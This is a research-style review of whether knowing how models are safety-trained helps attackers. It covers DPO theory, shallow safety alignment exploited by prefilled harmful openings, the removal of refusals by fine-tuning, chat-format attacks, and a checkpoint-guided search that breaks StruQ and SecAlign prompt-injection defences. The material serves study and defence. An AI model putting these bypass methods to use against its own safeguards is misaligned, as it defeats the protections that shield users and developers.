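# Can knowledge of training algorithms let an attacker bypass a model's trained safety behaviour?

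## Safety training and what an attacker may know about it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore hostile instructions. Researchers and companies have published many of the methods, and a few have published the data too, so an attacker can study how models are trained to refuse.

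Knowing a model's training algorithm may help an attacker, and so may having its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. These two effects are easy to confuse because most studies give the attacker more knowledge and more access to the weights at the same time.

### From base model to refusal

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Its training is easy to follow because Ai2 has published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage, and the release includes the data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training).

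For example, a user might ask a model for a rhyme that mocks a colleague's stammer. The model could write the rhyme, or it could decline and offer a funny birthday verse instead.

In pretraining, the version with seven billion weights (7B) learned only to predict the next token, over up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Two shorter stages followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other meant to help the model handle long documents. The result is the base model. Given the request about the stammer, a base model may write the rhyme, decline, or add three more requests of the same kind, because the web contains text that continues in each of these ways.

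Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer shows the model the request together with the refusal, and training raises the probability of each token of the refusal. The mocking rhyme isn't in this data, so it becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. The 7B Think model is the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts in its SFT data (4%) concern safety, and Ai2 used DeepSeek R1, another company's model, to answer them.

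Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, with the better one labelled, to make that answer more likely relative to the other. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model on their choices to score answers. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. DPO trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference.

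Olmo 3 uses DPO. The Think version's data come from 200,000 prompts, roughly 12,000 of them about safety, and no person ranked the answers. Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and each rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, on the theory that pairs are useful because of a consistent gap in quality. Under this rule, the preferred answer to the stammer request could be one that complies and the rejected answer one that refuses. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the safety data instead come from the model being trained, which writes several answers to each harmful prompt, plus one refusal under a special instruction, so that the candidates always include a refusal.

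Olmo 3 then goes through a last stage of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics and coding problems, and another model grades its conversation. None of the four categories of prompts in this stage is safety, but the stage can still change the model's refusals. When Ai2 extended it from 750 to 2,300 steps for the 32B Think model, using the same prompts, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 out of 100. For the 7B Instruct model, which answers without written reasoning, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 89.9 to 87.6.

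Outside researchers have since measured the effects of these stages. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints and used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the answers. On SORRY-Bench, a public set of such requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.0% after the Instruct version's SFT. The share rose again after DPO and was 3.9% for the final model. On a second set, AILuminate, the shares were 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% for the SFT model and 9.8% for the final model. SFT produced nearly all of the measured reduction in unsafe answers, and DPO made the results slightly worse. Knowing that a developer used DPO therefore gives very little information about how firmly a particular model refuses.

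### Levels of knowledge

What an attacker knows about the training can therefore mean quite different things:

1. The general method. The attacker knows that developers use SFT, RLHF or DPO, and what each of them does. The public literature supplies this for any model.
2. The training recipe of the model under attack: which algorithm, which data, which settings, and in what order the stages ran.
3. Artefacts of the training: the base model's weights, the checkpoints, and the reward model if the developer used one.
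4. The details of any added defence, such as a filter in front of the model, a hidden instruction, or a secret phrase that a detector looks for.

The list is not a ladder. An employee's leak might reveal how a filter works to someone who knows nothing of the recipe.

Access to training artefacts adds more to knowledge of the recipe than it may seem, because the holder can run experiments with them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) did this for a harmless purpose, to study what evidence training leaves about which texts a model has seen. It started from the checkpoint that OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, had reached at the end of the first pretraining stage, and ran the later stages with Ai2's published data. With the recipe alone, the researchers would have had to repeat the first stage too. Someone with the right artefacts can also compare the base model with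 the finished one and measure what the safety training changed.

### Levels of access

Access means what the attacker can do to the model, and it has three levels. The attacker can send prompts and read the answers, use a fine-tuning service, or hold the weights. In a fine-tuning service, the developer trains a closed model on a customer's data without handing over the weights.

| Access | What the attacker can do | A typical attacker | What that attacker usually knows of the training |
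|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send text and read answers, sometimes with the probabilities behind them | A member of the public with an account on a closed chatbot | The general method |
| Fine-tuning service | Submit training examples, then prompt the altered model | A paying customer of the developer | The general method, and whatever the developer discloses about the service |
| Weights | Inspect, retrain and run the model on private machines | Someone who downloads an open-weight model | Anything from the general method to the full recipe and artefacts |

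An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. Access to the weights alone reveals little about how the developer trained the model. Olmo 3 comes with its training recipe and base model, while Qwen3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, has no released base model. Someone with the weights of Olmo 3 could therefore know much more about its training than someone with the same access to Qwen3 32B.

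The field's usual terms blur the difference between access to a model and knowledge of how it was trained. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a "white-box" attacker as one with complete knowledge of the target model, which covers its architecture, weights and internal states, and the ability to compute how any output depends on them. An attacker could have all of this without ever having seen a training example. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers into seven types, from the ordinary user to the insider, and describes each under the joint heading "Access and knowledge". Grouping the two is reasonable for planning a defence, since they tend to occur together, but it doesn't help identify which of them made an attack succeed.

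Which knowledge is useful to an attacker also depends on their access to the model. Details of a filter that runs on the developer's servers may help someone who can only send prompts and has to get past it, but they don't help someone who runs the weights on their own hardware, because the filter isn't applied there.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The attacker is normally the user, and the model ends up violating the developer's wishes. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and waits for a model to read them while working for someone else. For example, a shop might hide a line in its web page telling any AI assistant to recommend the shop. If a customer's assistant obeys, the customer is the victim, even though they did nothing unusual.

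Writers do not use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" consistently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a jailbreak can be the goal of a prompt injection, and that injections also serve other ends, such as stealing data or misusing a model's tools. The distinction matters here because some of the best evidence about informed attackers concerns injections and only partly applies to jailbreaks. A defence against injections can try to separate the user's words, which the model should obey, from the material that it merely reads. A defence against jailbreaks cannot use this separation, since the hostile words are the user's own. Success is also often easier to establish for an injection, for example by checking whether the assistant sent an email. For a jailbreak, somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it was harmful.

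### What a success rate measures

Researchers mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the defence was meant to prevent. This rate depends on the model, but at least as much on who judges the answers, which requests are tested, and how hard the attacker tries.

Latif and colleagues found that Olmo 3's DPO stage made the 7B Instruct model less safe. On Ai2's own safety tests, the stage made the model very slightly safer, raising its score from 89.5 to 89.9. Both results can be right because the tests differ.

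The judge is usually another model, so a jailbreak that fools the model under attack may fool the judge as well. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand for this reason. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a classifier that flags unsafe text, reports using two other judges, rather than Qwen3Guard itself, to score the model from its safety-training experiment, since training can produce answers that satisfy a particular scorer without being any safer.

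A model's measured safety also depends on how missing answers are counted. Latif and colleagues audited VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and found that it gave no final answer to more than a third of the AILuminate prompts. Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe lowers the rate to 11.7%, although giving no answer is not the same as refusing.

Rewording a harmful request can make a model much more likely to comply. Latif and colleagues rephrased a set of harmful requests in twenty styles. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those rephrased in the most effective style. A developer who tested only the originals would have reported the 13.1% rate in good faith, without discovering the higher one.

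An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker can make. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who can try three hundred times has a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent attacker learns from failures, so a low per-attempt rate is even less reassuring than this calculation suggests.

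### The enemy knows the system

Long before language models existed, cryptographers considered attackers who know how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, which Financial Cryptography's *Kerckhoffs' 6 principles from 1883* (2004) lists in English. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they wish. Engineers now combine the two as Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key.

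The reasoning is that designs leak through captured machines, former staff or patient study, and replacing a design takes years, while replacing a key takes a minute.

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes a watermark for machine-written text that applies the principle to a language model. While the model writes, software nudges it towards the words on one of several lists, and the grammar of each sentence determines which list applies to the next. A detector later looks for sentences with too many words from a single list. The whole procedure is public, including the grammar rules. Only the contents of the lists are secret, and they come from one random number, the seed. A forger who knows the full design still has to work out the lists from watermarked text.

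Safety training has no obvious counterpart to that seed. A model's tendency to refuse is spread through its weights, which follow from the training recipe. If the recipe leaks and helps attackers, the developer cannot quickly replace it. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, the stages after pretraining took about nine days on a large cluster, and a second run with the same methods might well produce a model with much the same weaknesses. A closed model's weights are secret, as a key is, but changing them takes a lot of time and computing.

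Keeping a training recipe private can still be reasonable. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies the principle to openness in AI, distinguishes obscurity as the main protection from obscurity as one measure among many. Kerckhoffs warned against relying on obscurity. A developer can withhold details and still have a sound defence, provided the defence would still work if those details became public.

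Testing against an attacker who knows the details of the safety training would show whether that knowledge helps, but developers often do not do this. Suppose a developer gathers a thousand known jailbreaks, trains a model to refuse them, and tests it on a few hundred more from the same sources. The attack success rate is near zero, but the people who wrote those jailbreaks aimed them at other models and had never seen this defence. The test shows only that old attacks no longer work. An adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against the particular defence, can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the defences' designers had reported success rates near zero.

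That gap does not measure the value of knowing the defence, because the attackers in that study also had ample computing power and more than 500 people took part in its human trials. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. A developer also learns little from such a worst-case test about ordinary attackers who try a list of old jailbreaks, whom a weak filter may well stop. To measure the effect of knowledge alone, an experimenter has to hold access and budget fixed and change only what the attacker knows.

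## What the theory of preference training implies

The mathematics of preference optimisation is public, so anyone can work out what an ideal run would do to a model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives DPO from the same objective as RLHF, which is to achieve a high reward while staying close to the starting model.

### The objective and its solution

Training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

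E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is a prompt and y is a complete answer to it.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the base model, which here means the model just before preference optimisation, usually the product of SFT.
- r(x, y) is the reward, a number that says how good the answer is.
- E is the average over the training prompts and over the answers that π writes to them.
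- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting from the base model.

The problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Ideal training multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by a factor that depends only on the reward and β, then rescales the results.

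Suppose a base model receives a harmful request. It refuses with probability 0.2, complies with probability 0.7 and evades with probability 0.1, perhaps by changing the subject. The rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward / β) | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.2 | 1 | 1.478 | 0.88 |
| Complies | 0.7 | −1 | 0.095 | 0.06 |
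| Evades | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.06 |

The trained model still complies about 6% of the time, which is the best possible result under the objective. A model that always refused would get the full reward of 1 but lose 0.80 to the penalty for drift, leaving a score of 0.20. The model in the table gets a reward of 0.83 and loses 0.57, leaving 0.26. The compliance rate depends heavily on β. If β were 2, the trained model would comply about half the time, and if it were 0.1, about seven times in a billion.

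Real training may not reach this solution. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to write positive film reviews, with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. Both methods optimise the objective above. DPO achieved higher reward at every level of drift, even when PPO used the true reward, so PPO, at least, had not found the best available model.

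### How DPO uses the same relation

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The difference in reward between y₁ and y₂ is therefore β times the difference between their log-ratios, where an answer's log-ratio is log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

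In the example, the log-ratio is 1.49 for refusing and −2.51 for complying. The difference is 4, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 2, which is the gap between the original rewards of 1 and −1.

DPO combines this relation with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of how people choose, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the reward gap. The chance is 50% when the gap is 0 and about 88% when it is 2. DPO replaces the reward gap with the log-ratio expression and adjusts π so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones. At the start π equals π₀, so every gap is 0 and the predicted chance is 50% for every pair. As training proceeds, DPO makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

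### The reward that any trained model implies

Someone who can compute probabilities under both the base model and the trained model can therefore measure the reward gap between any two answers, without seeing a reward model or any preference data. The reward measured here is the implicit reward, which the trained model behaves as if it maximised. For example, someone with Olmo 3's checkpoints from before and after DPO could measure how far that stage favoured declining the request to mock a colleague's stammer over writing the rhyme.

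The comparison doesn't fully determine the rewards. Rewards of 101, 99 and 100 would have produced the same trained model as 1, −1 and 0, and so would doubling every reward along with β. Without β, the comparison gives only the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

The solution also applies to models trained without a reward. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that any preference-aligned model fits the RLHF framework, because one can always construct a "secret" reward for it. Substituting the reward β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) into the solution cancels the base probabilities and makes Z(x) equal one, leaving π. The trained model is therefore the exact optimum for that reward, whether SFT, RLHF, DPO or an unpublished method produced it. The only condition is that the base model gives some probability to every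 answer the trained model can write, and ordinary language models do.

Hiding the algorithm's name therefore does little against someone who has both the base model and the trained model, since comparing them doesn't require the name. Withholding the base model is a bigger obstacle. An attacker who can only send prompts is even worse off, and would first have to recover the missing details from the model's answers. Researchers have used the implicit reward to guide automated searches for jailbreaks.

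However, the result holds for every model, so it cannot distinguish a good training run from a bad one. If training failed to teach the model to refuse a request, the implicit reward favours complying with it. The implicit reward describes what the model ended up doing, which may differ from what the developer rewarded. The result also doesn't identify the prompts on which the model will fail, which are what an attacker wants.

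The developer's own reward may also differ from what the developer wanted. A learned reward model only approximates people's judgements, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that its errors reduce the improvement in the true reward. He also derives a ceiling on the improvement that any algorithm can achieve for a given drift. The ceiling grows with the square root of the KL divergence, provided that extreme rewards are rare enough among the base model's answers. In the worked example, the KL divergence is 1.14, the simplest version of the ceiling is 1.51, and the average reward rises by 1.33. A better algorithm could not raise the ceiling, which is another reason why an attacker learns less from the algorithm's name than from the base model.

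### A lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak

Theorists have offered several explanations of why trained refusals fail, including a statistical bound, a claim about the first words of answers, and a claim about reversion to pretrained behaviour. None of these three includes a variable for what the attacker knows about the training, so they can't show whether knowing the training method helps a real attacker, or how long an attack would take with or without that knowledge.

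Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, set out conditions under which safety training cannot rule out jailbreaks. They divide each prompt into a concept (what the prompt is about) and a query (the wording around it). In their framework, the attacker can change only the wording.

For one harmful concept, imagine a list of all n answers that the model might give, some harmful and some safe. The model's response to a prompt is then a set of n probabilities, which we can picture as a point in a space. In one region, the harmful zone, the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least some small threshold p. The remainder is the safe zone. Safety training tries to put the point for the plainly worded request in the safe zone, and the attacker tries to move it out by changing the wording. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can move it a distance of up to ε. They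 then prove that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(a_ε))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number a_ε grows with the attacker's reach, ε, and with the share of harmful answers in the list. As it grows, 1 − Φ(a_ε) shrinks towards zero, and less of the space lies beyond the attacker's reach. The factor γₛ describes how densely training places models in that region, compared with spreading them evenly over the whole space.

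Suppose 1 − Φ(a_ε) is 0.25. The bound is 75% if γₛ is 1 and 50% if γₛ is 2. If γₛ is 4 or more, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative. Good safety training would make γₛ large, so the theorem doesn't rule out a developer succeeding. Su and colleagues think this is unrealistic because the harmful answers a model absorbs in pretraining far outnumber the safe ones people can write by hand. But the number of answers doesn't determine how much probability training leaves on each of them.

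The bound is also a probability over models, not an attack success rate. It is the chance that some permitted wording jailbreaks a model drawn at random from all those that training might have produced. It does not measure how hard that wording is to find. The attacker's reach, ε, is also an assumption of the theorem, which does not explain what determines it. Su and colleagues suggest that a bigger computing budget would increase ε, and knowledge of the training might do the same.

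Two further assumptions concern the answers. The first is that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, so rewording only shifts probability among them. The second is that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible. Su and colleagues defend the second by pointing to the KL term. In the solution above, each trained probability is the base probability times a positive number, so every answer the base model can give keeps a probability above zero. This is correct but proves little by itself, since ordinary language models give every text some probability. Showing that a harmful answer's probability is above zero does not show whether it is closer to seven in a billion, which would not worry a developer, or to 6%, which would.

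The proposed remedy, which follows from the diagnosis, is to compare the model's answer to a harmful prompt during training with the base model's answer to a safer version of that prompt. The safer version adds a reminder to follow ethical standards. If, in the earlier example, the reminder makes the base model refuse 60% of the time and comply 30% of the time, the trained model's probability of complying falls from 6% to about 1%.

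The measured gain was smaller. Su and colleagues trained one small model with ordinary DPO and with the modified version, and tested each in eleven ways, from plain harmful requests to established automated attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 requests from a second set, AdvBench. The attack methods were the same for both versions, so the comparison tests the defence but does not show whether knowing about it would help an attacker.

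### Safety in the first few words

A model writes an answer token by token, so the log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The token log-ratios therefore show where in an answer safety training changed the model's probabilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this using the weights of two open-weight model families, Llama 2 and Gemma. They produced harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and computed the KL divergence between the base model and the safety-trained model at every token position. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

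A simple test shows how much those first tokens affect whether a model gives harmful answers. The Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had been through safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that instructions seldom follow such an apology. A developer could therefore get nearly all of the measured safety by training a model to begin with one.

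Llama 2's safety training is weak when the first words of a harmful answer are already in place, and the model continues such answers more than half the time. Exploiting this requires control over how the answer begins, which anyone with a model's weights has. In 2024, Anthropic's interface also gave customers this control over its Claude models.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training stops at the first words of an answer because of the training data. People who write examples for SFT do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model receives rewards only for answers it writes itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to switch to a refusal.

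Real training departs here from the ideal solution, which covers every answer, including those that never come up in training. Suppose a base model that has begun to comply continues 95% of the time and switches to a refusal 5% of the time. If the reward were 1 for switching and −1 for continuing, with β still at 0.5, the ideal trained model would switch about 74% of the time. The objective would therefore produce deep safety if the reward favoured late refusals and they came up in training. If the reward were equally low whether or not the model switched, even ideal training would leave the 95% unchanged.

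Later theory attributes part of the cause to the learning process. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals under SFT, RLHF and DPO because they influence everything that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that, under SFT and DPO, repeated small updates keep changing the early tokens and barely change the late ones. The main assumption is, roughly, that a base model already continues an answer in the way it began, which leaves little to correct at later positions. The proof holds for a fixed number of updates from such a model, and a developer can break the assumption by adding unusual data.

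Qi and colleagues did roughly that by training Llama 2's chat model on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. Meta had not published the model's safety-training pipeline, so the researchers added this step to the finished model instead of building it into the original training. When the model's answer was made to begin with a very short harmful opening, the attack success rate dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%. For an automated attack that adds optimised text to the prompt, it dropped from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The extra training made the model only slightly less useful on ordinary requests.

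Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, then tried much longer harmful openings, up to thousands of tokens. After 500 tokens, the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B almost never refused to continue. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, so the extra training moved the point of failure further into the answer without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens.

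Zhang and colleagues' defence does not change the model's weights. At intervals during an answer, software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and if the model then produces a refusal, the software stops the original answer. A second version instead applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activity at that marker. This version stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, across several model families. The models' internal activity therefore still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones at depths where their text showed no sign of the difference. Safety training is shallow in its effect on what these models write, but less clearly so in its effect on their internal activity.

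The harmful openings in this test came from a separate model and were not tuned against the classifier, so the near-perfect figure is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an adaptive attack.

Other work finds the effects of safety methods elsewhere in the answer. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a method that adjusts answers as the model generates them, and finds signs of refusal at all positions, not only the first few. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer, and most of the training's effect is on that assessment.

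An attacker who knows only that a developer used SFT or DPO can guess that the model's protection depends mostly on the opening words of its answers, but these exceptions mean the guess may be wrong. With the training recipe, the attacker could tell whether it is right for a particular model, for example by checking whether the data included answers that start to comply and then refuse.

### Reversion towards pretraining

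Further training can also remove refusals, and Qi and colleagues found that it also changes the first tokens of an answer more than the later ones. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason for the fragility, which is that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent, because a code based on the model needs fewer bits to store text that is more probable under the model. Suppose a model has been trained on a large pretraining dataset and an alignment dataset k times smaller, and someone then trains it on a third dataset that is tiny compared with either. Ji and colleagues prove that the model then compresses both earlier datasets less well,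 and that its loss on the alignment data grows k times as fast as its loss on the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. If pretraining used ten thousand times as much data as alignment, a little further training would damage the alignment roughly ten thousand times as fast as it damaged what the model learned in pretraining.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the size of a dataset corresponding to a spring's stiffness. The same force acts on both springs, and the less stiff one stretches further.

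The proof simplifies training in two ways. It assumes that the probabilities of texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts account for much of the total probability, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main theoretical limitation of their work. It also treats the model as a compressor of all the datasets pooled together, so the order of the training stages has no effect. In practice, developers put safety training near the end, where a small amount of data can have a large effect. Olmo 3's SFT data are tiny compared with its pretraining data, yet SFT removed most of the unsafe answers in Latif and colleagues' tests, so the amount of data cannot be the only factor that matters.

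Ji and colleagues also ran experiments on open-weight models. In the first, they saved three successive checkpoints during SFT, then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The difference was sometimes wide (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327). Ji and colleagues conclude that models resist moving away from pretraining, although a lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

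In a second experiment, which bears more directly on safety, models were trained on different amounts of safe data and then on unsafe data. An automatic scorer rated their answers. The models with more safe training scored better at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. Their higher starting scores may explain some of the faster fall, since they had further to drop, but not the lower final scores. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

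If the account is right, it helps attackers who can retrain a model, through its weights or a fine-tuning service, but not those who can only send prompts. These attackers need to know very little about the training recipe, because the prediction depends on there being far more pretraining data than safety data, which they can safely assume of almost any large language model. It is uncertain how far the prediction applies to current systems, since the largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity over a full course of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

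## Experiments that vary the attacker's knowledge

Knowing how safety training generally works gives an attacker some idea of where refusals will fail, even without a particular model's training recipe. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this reasoning to identify two failure modes, which it traces to data and training.

They called one failure mode "competing objectives". Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Training also penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so when a harmful request comes with harmless-looking instructions, the model has been trained both to follow them and to refuse. The other, "mismatched generalisation", arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that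 its safety data never covered. If those data were almost entirely in English, for example, a model might refuse to write the rhyme about a colleague's stammer when asked in English, but write it when asked in another language it had learned in pretraining.

Someone who knows only the general method can make both predictions. Knowing the training recipe could make them more precise, since someone who had seen the safety data could look for forms of request missing from it. It is unclear from the argument how much time this would save.

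Later papers still use the two failure modes but haven't settled how much they explain. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for failure are "insufficiently understood". It refines the account using the domains of language that training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques support mismatched generalisation, on the theory that a model may resist each technique alone but not the combination. Latif and colleagues' finding that rewording can make a model far more likely to comply also fits mismatched generalisation, although it doesn't show that gaps in the safety data were the cause.

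A more specific thing an attacker can know is the chat format, the fixed layout of markers that shows a model in training where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatBug* that knowing this format was enough to weaken the refusals of eight open and closed models, without access to their weights. Chat formats are often public, so a developer can seldom assume that an attacker doesn't know them.

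Few experiments compare attackers who have less public knowledge with attackers who don't.

### Auditing a defence with its own checkpoints

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. It tests two defences against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. Both train a model to obey the user and ignore any instructions in the material it reads. StruQ uses SFT, with special markers that separate the user's words from the material. SecAlign uses DPO, with answers to the user's request preferred over answers to the planted instruction.

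The designers of these defences had published their code and data, so Yang and colleagues could run the training themselves and save the checkpoints. They started with three open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 1.5B. All three had already been trained to follow instructions, but "base model" here means the model before the defence was applied.

Each test item contained a user's request and some material with a planted instruction to print one fixed word. The attacker could add a short text after the instruction, and the attack succeeded if the model's reply began with the fixed word. The attacker had the model's weights and knew the whole prompt, including the developer's instructions, which someone who plants text in a web page would not normally know.

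The standard test of such defences is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that uses a model's weights to find text to add to a prompt that makes a desired reply more likely. Against a well-defended model, the search often stalls because no small change to its starting text helps much. An auditor with access to training checkpoints can run the search first on an early checkpoint, where the defence is still weak, and use the text it finds as a starting point for later ones. The weights change only slightly from one checkpoint to the next, so text that works on one is probably close to text that works on the next.

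The results below are attack success rates, each over 50 items.

| Defence | Model | Standard search | Standard search with equal computing | Search with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2 1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
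| SecAlign | Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

SecAlign looked strongest on Llama 3, where the standard search succeeded 6% of the time. With checkpoints, the success rate was 88% on Llama 3 and 96% on Mistral.

A search through many checkpoints takes more steps than the standard search, so the longer search alone might explain the whole rise from 6% to 88%. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave the standard search as many steps as the checkpoint search had used on each item (the equal-computing column). Its success against SecAlign on Llama 3 rose to 12%, which leaves 76 percentage points that extra computing does not explain. Fifty items are enough to establish a difference this large, since the 95% intervals run from about 6% to 24% with equal computing and from about 76% to 94% with checkpoints.

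Computation mattered more against StruQ. On Llama 3, it accounted for 24 of the 74 percentage points by which the checkpoint search beat the standard search. That share is uncertain, because an appendix gives the standard search's result as 42% instead of 26%.

Better search methods did not close the gap either. Yang and colleagues tried several published improvements to the standard search against SecAlign on Llama 3. None used checkpoints, and their success rates ranged from 2% to 16%. One that started from text that had already worked on a different item against the same defended model reached 16%. An attacker who obtained someone else's successful attack would therefore have gained much less than one who obtained the checkpoints. Checkpoints also helped a different search algorithm, raising its success rate from 0% to 80% on 20 items. On 20 items with more varied planted instructions,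 the original algorithm succeeded 80% of the time with checkpoints, compared with 15% for the standard search with equal computing.

Success also depended on the number of checkpoints. When the researchers chose the checkpoints at which training was changing the weights most, the search succeeded on 20% of 20 items with five checkpoints and on at least 90% with 29 or more. In some of these comparisons, the search with more checkpoints succeeded more often and took fewer steps in total, which is further evidence that the amount of computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

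Yang and colleagues also looked for a reason inside the model by measuring attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Even before the search reached the finished model, the text it had found on intermediate checkpoints progressively shifted the finished model's attention from the user's request to the planted instruction, so the checkpoints were informative about the finished model.

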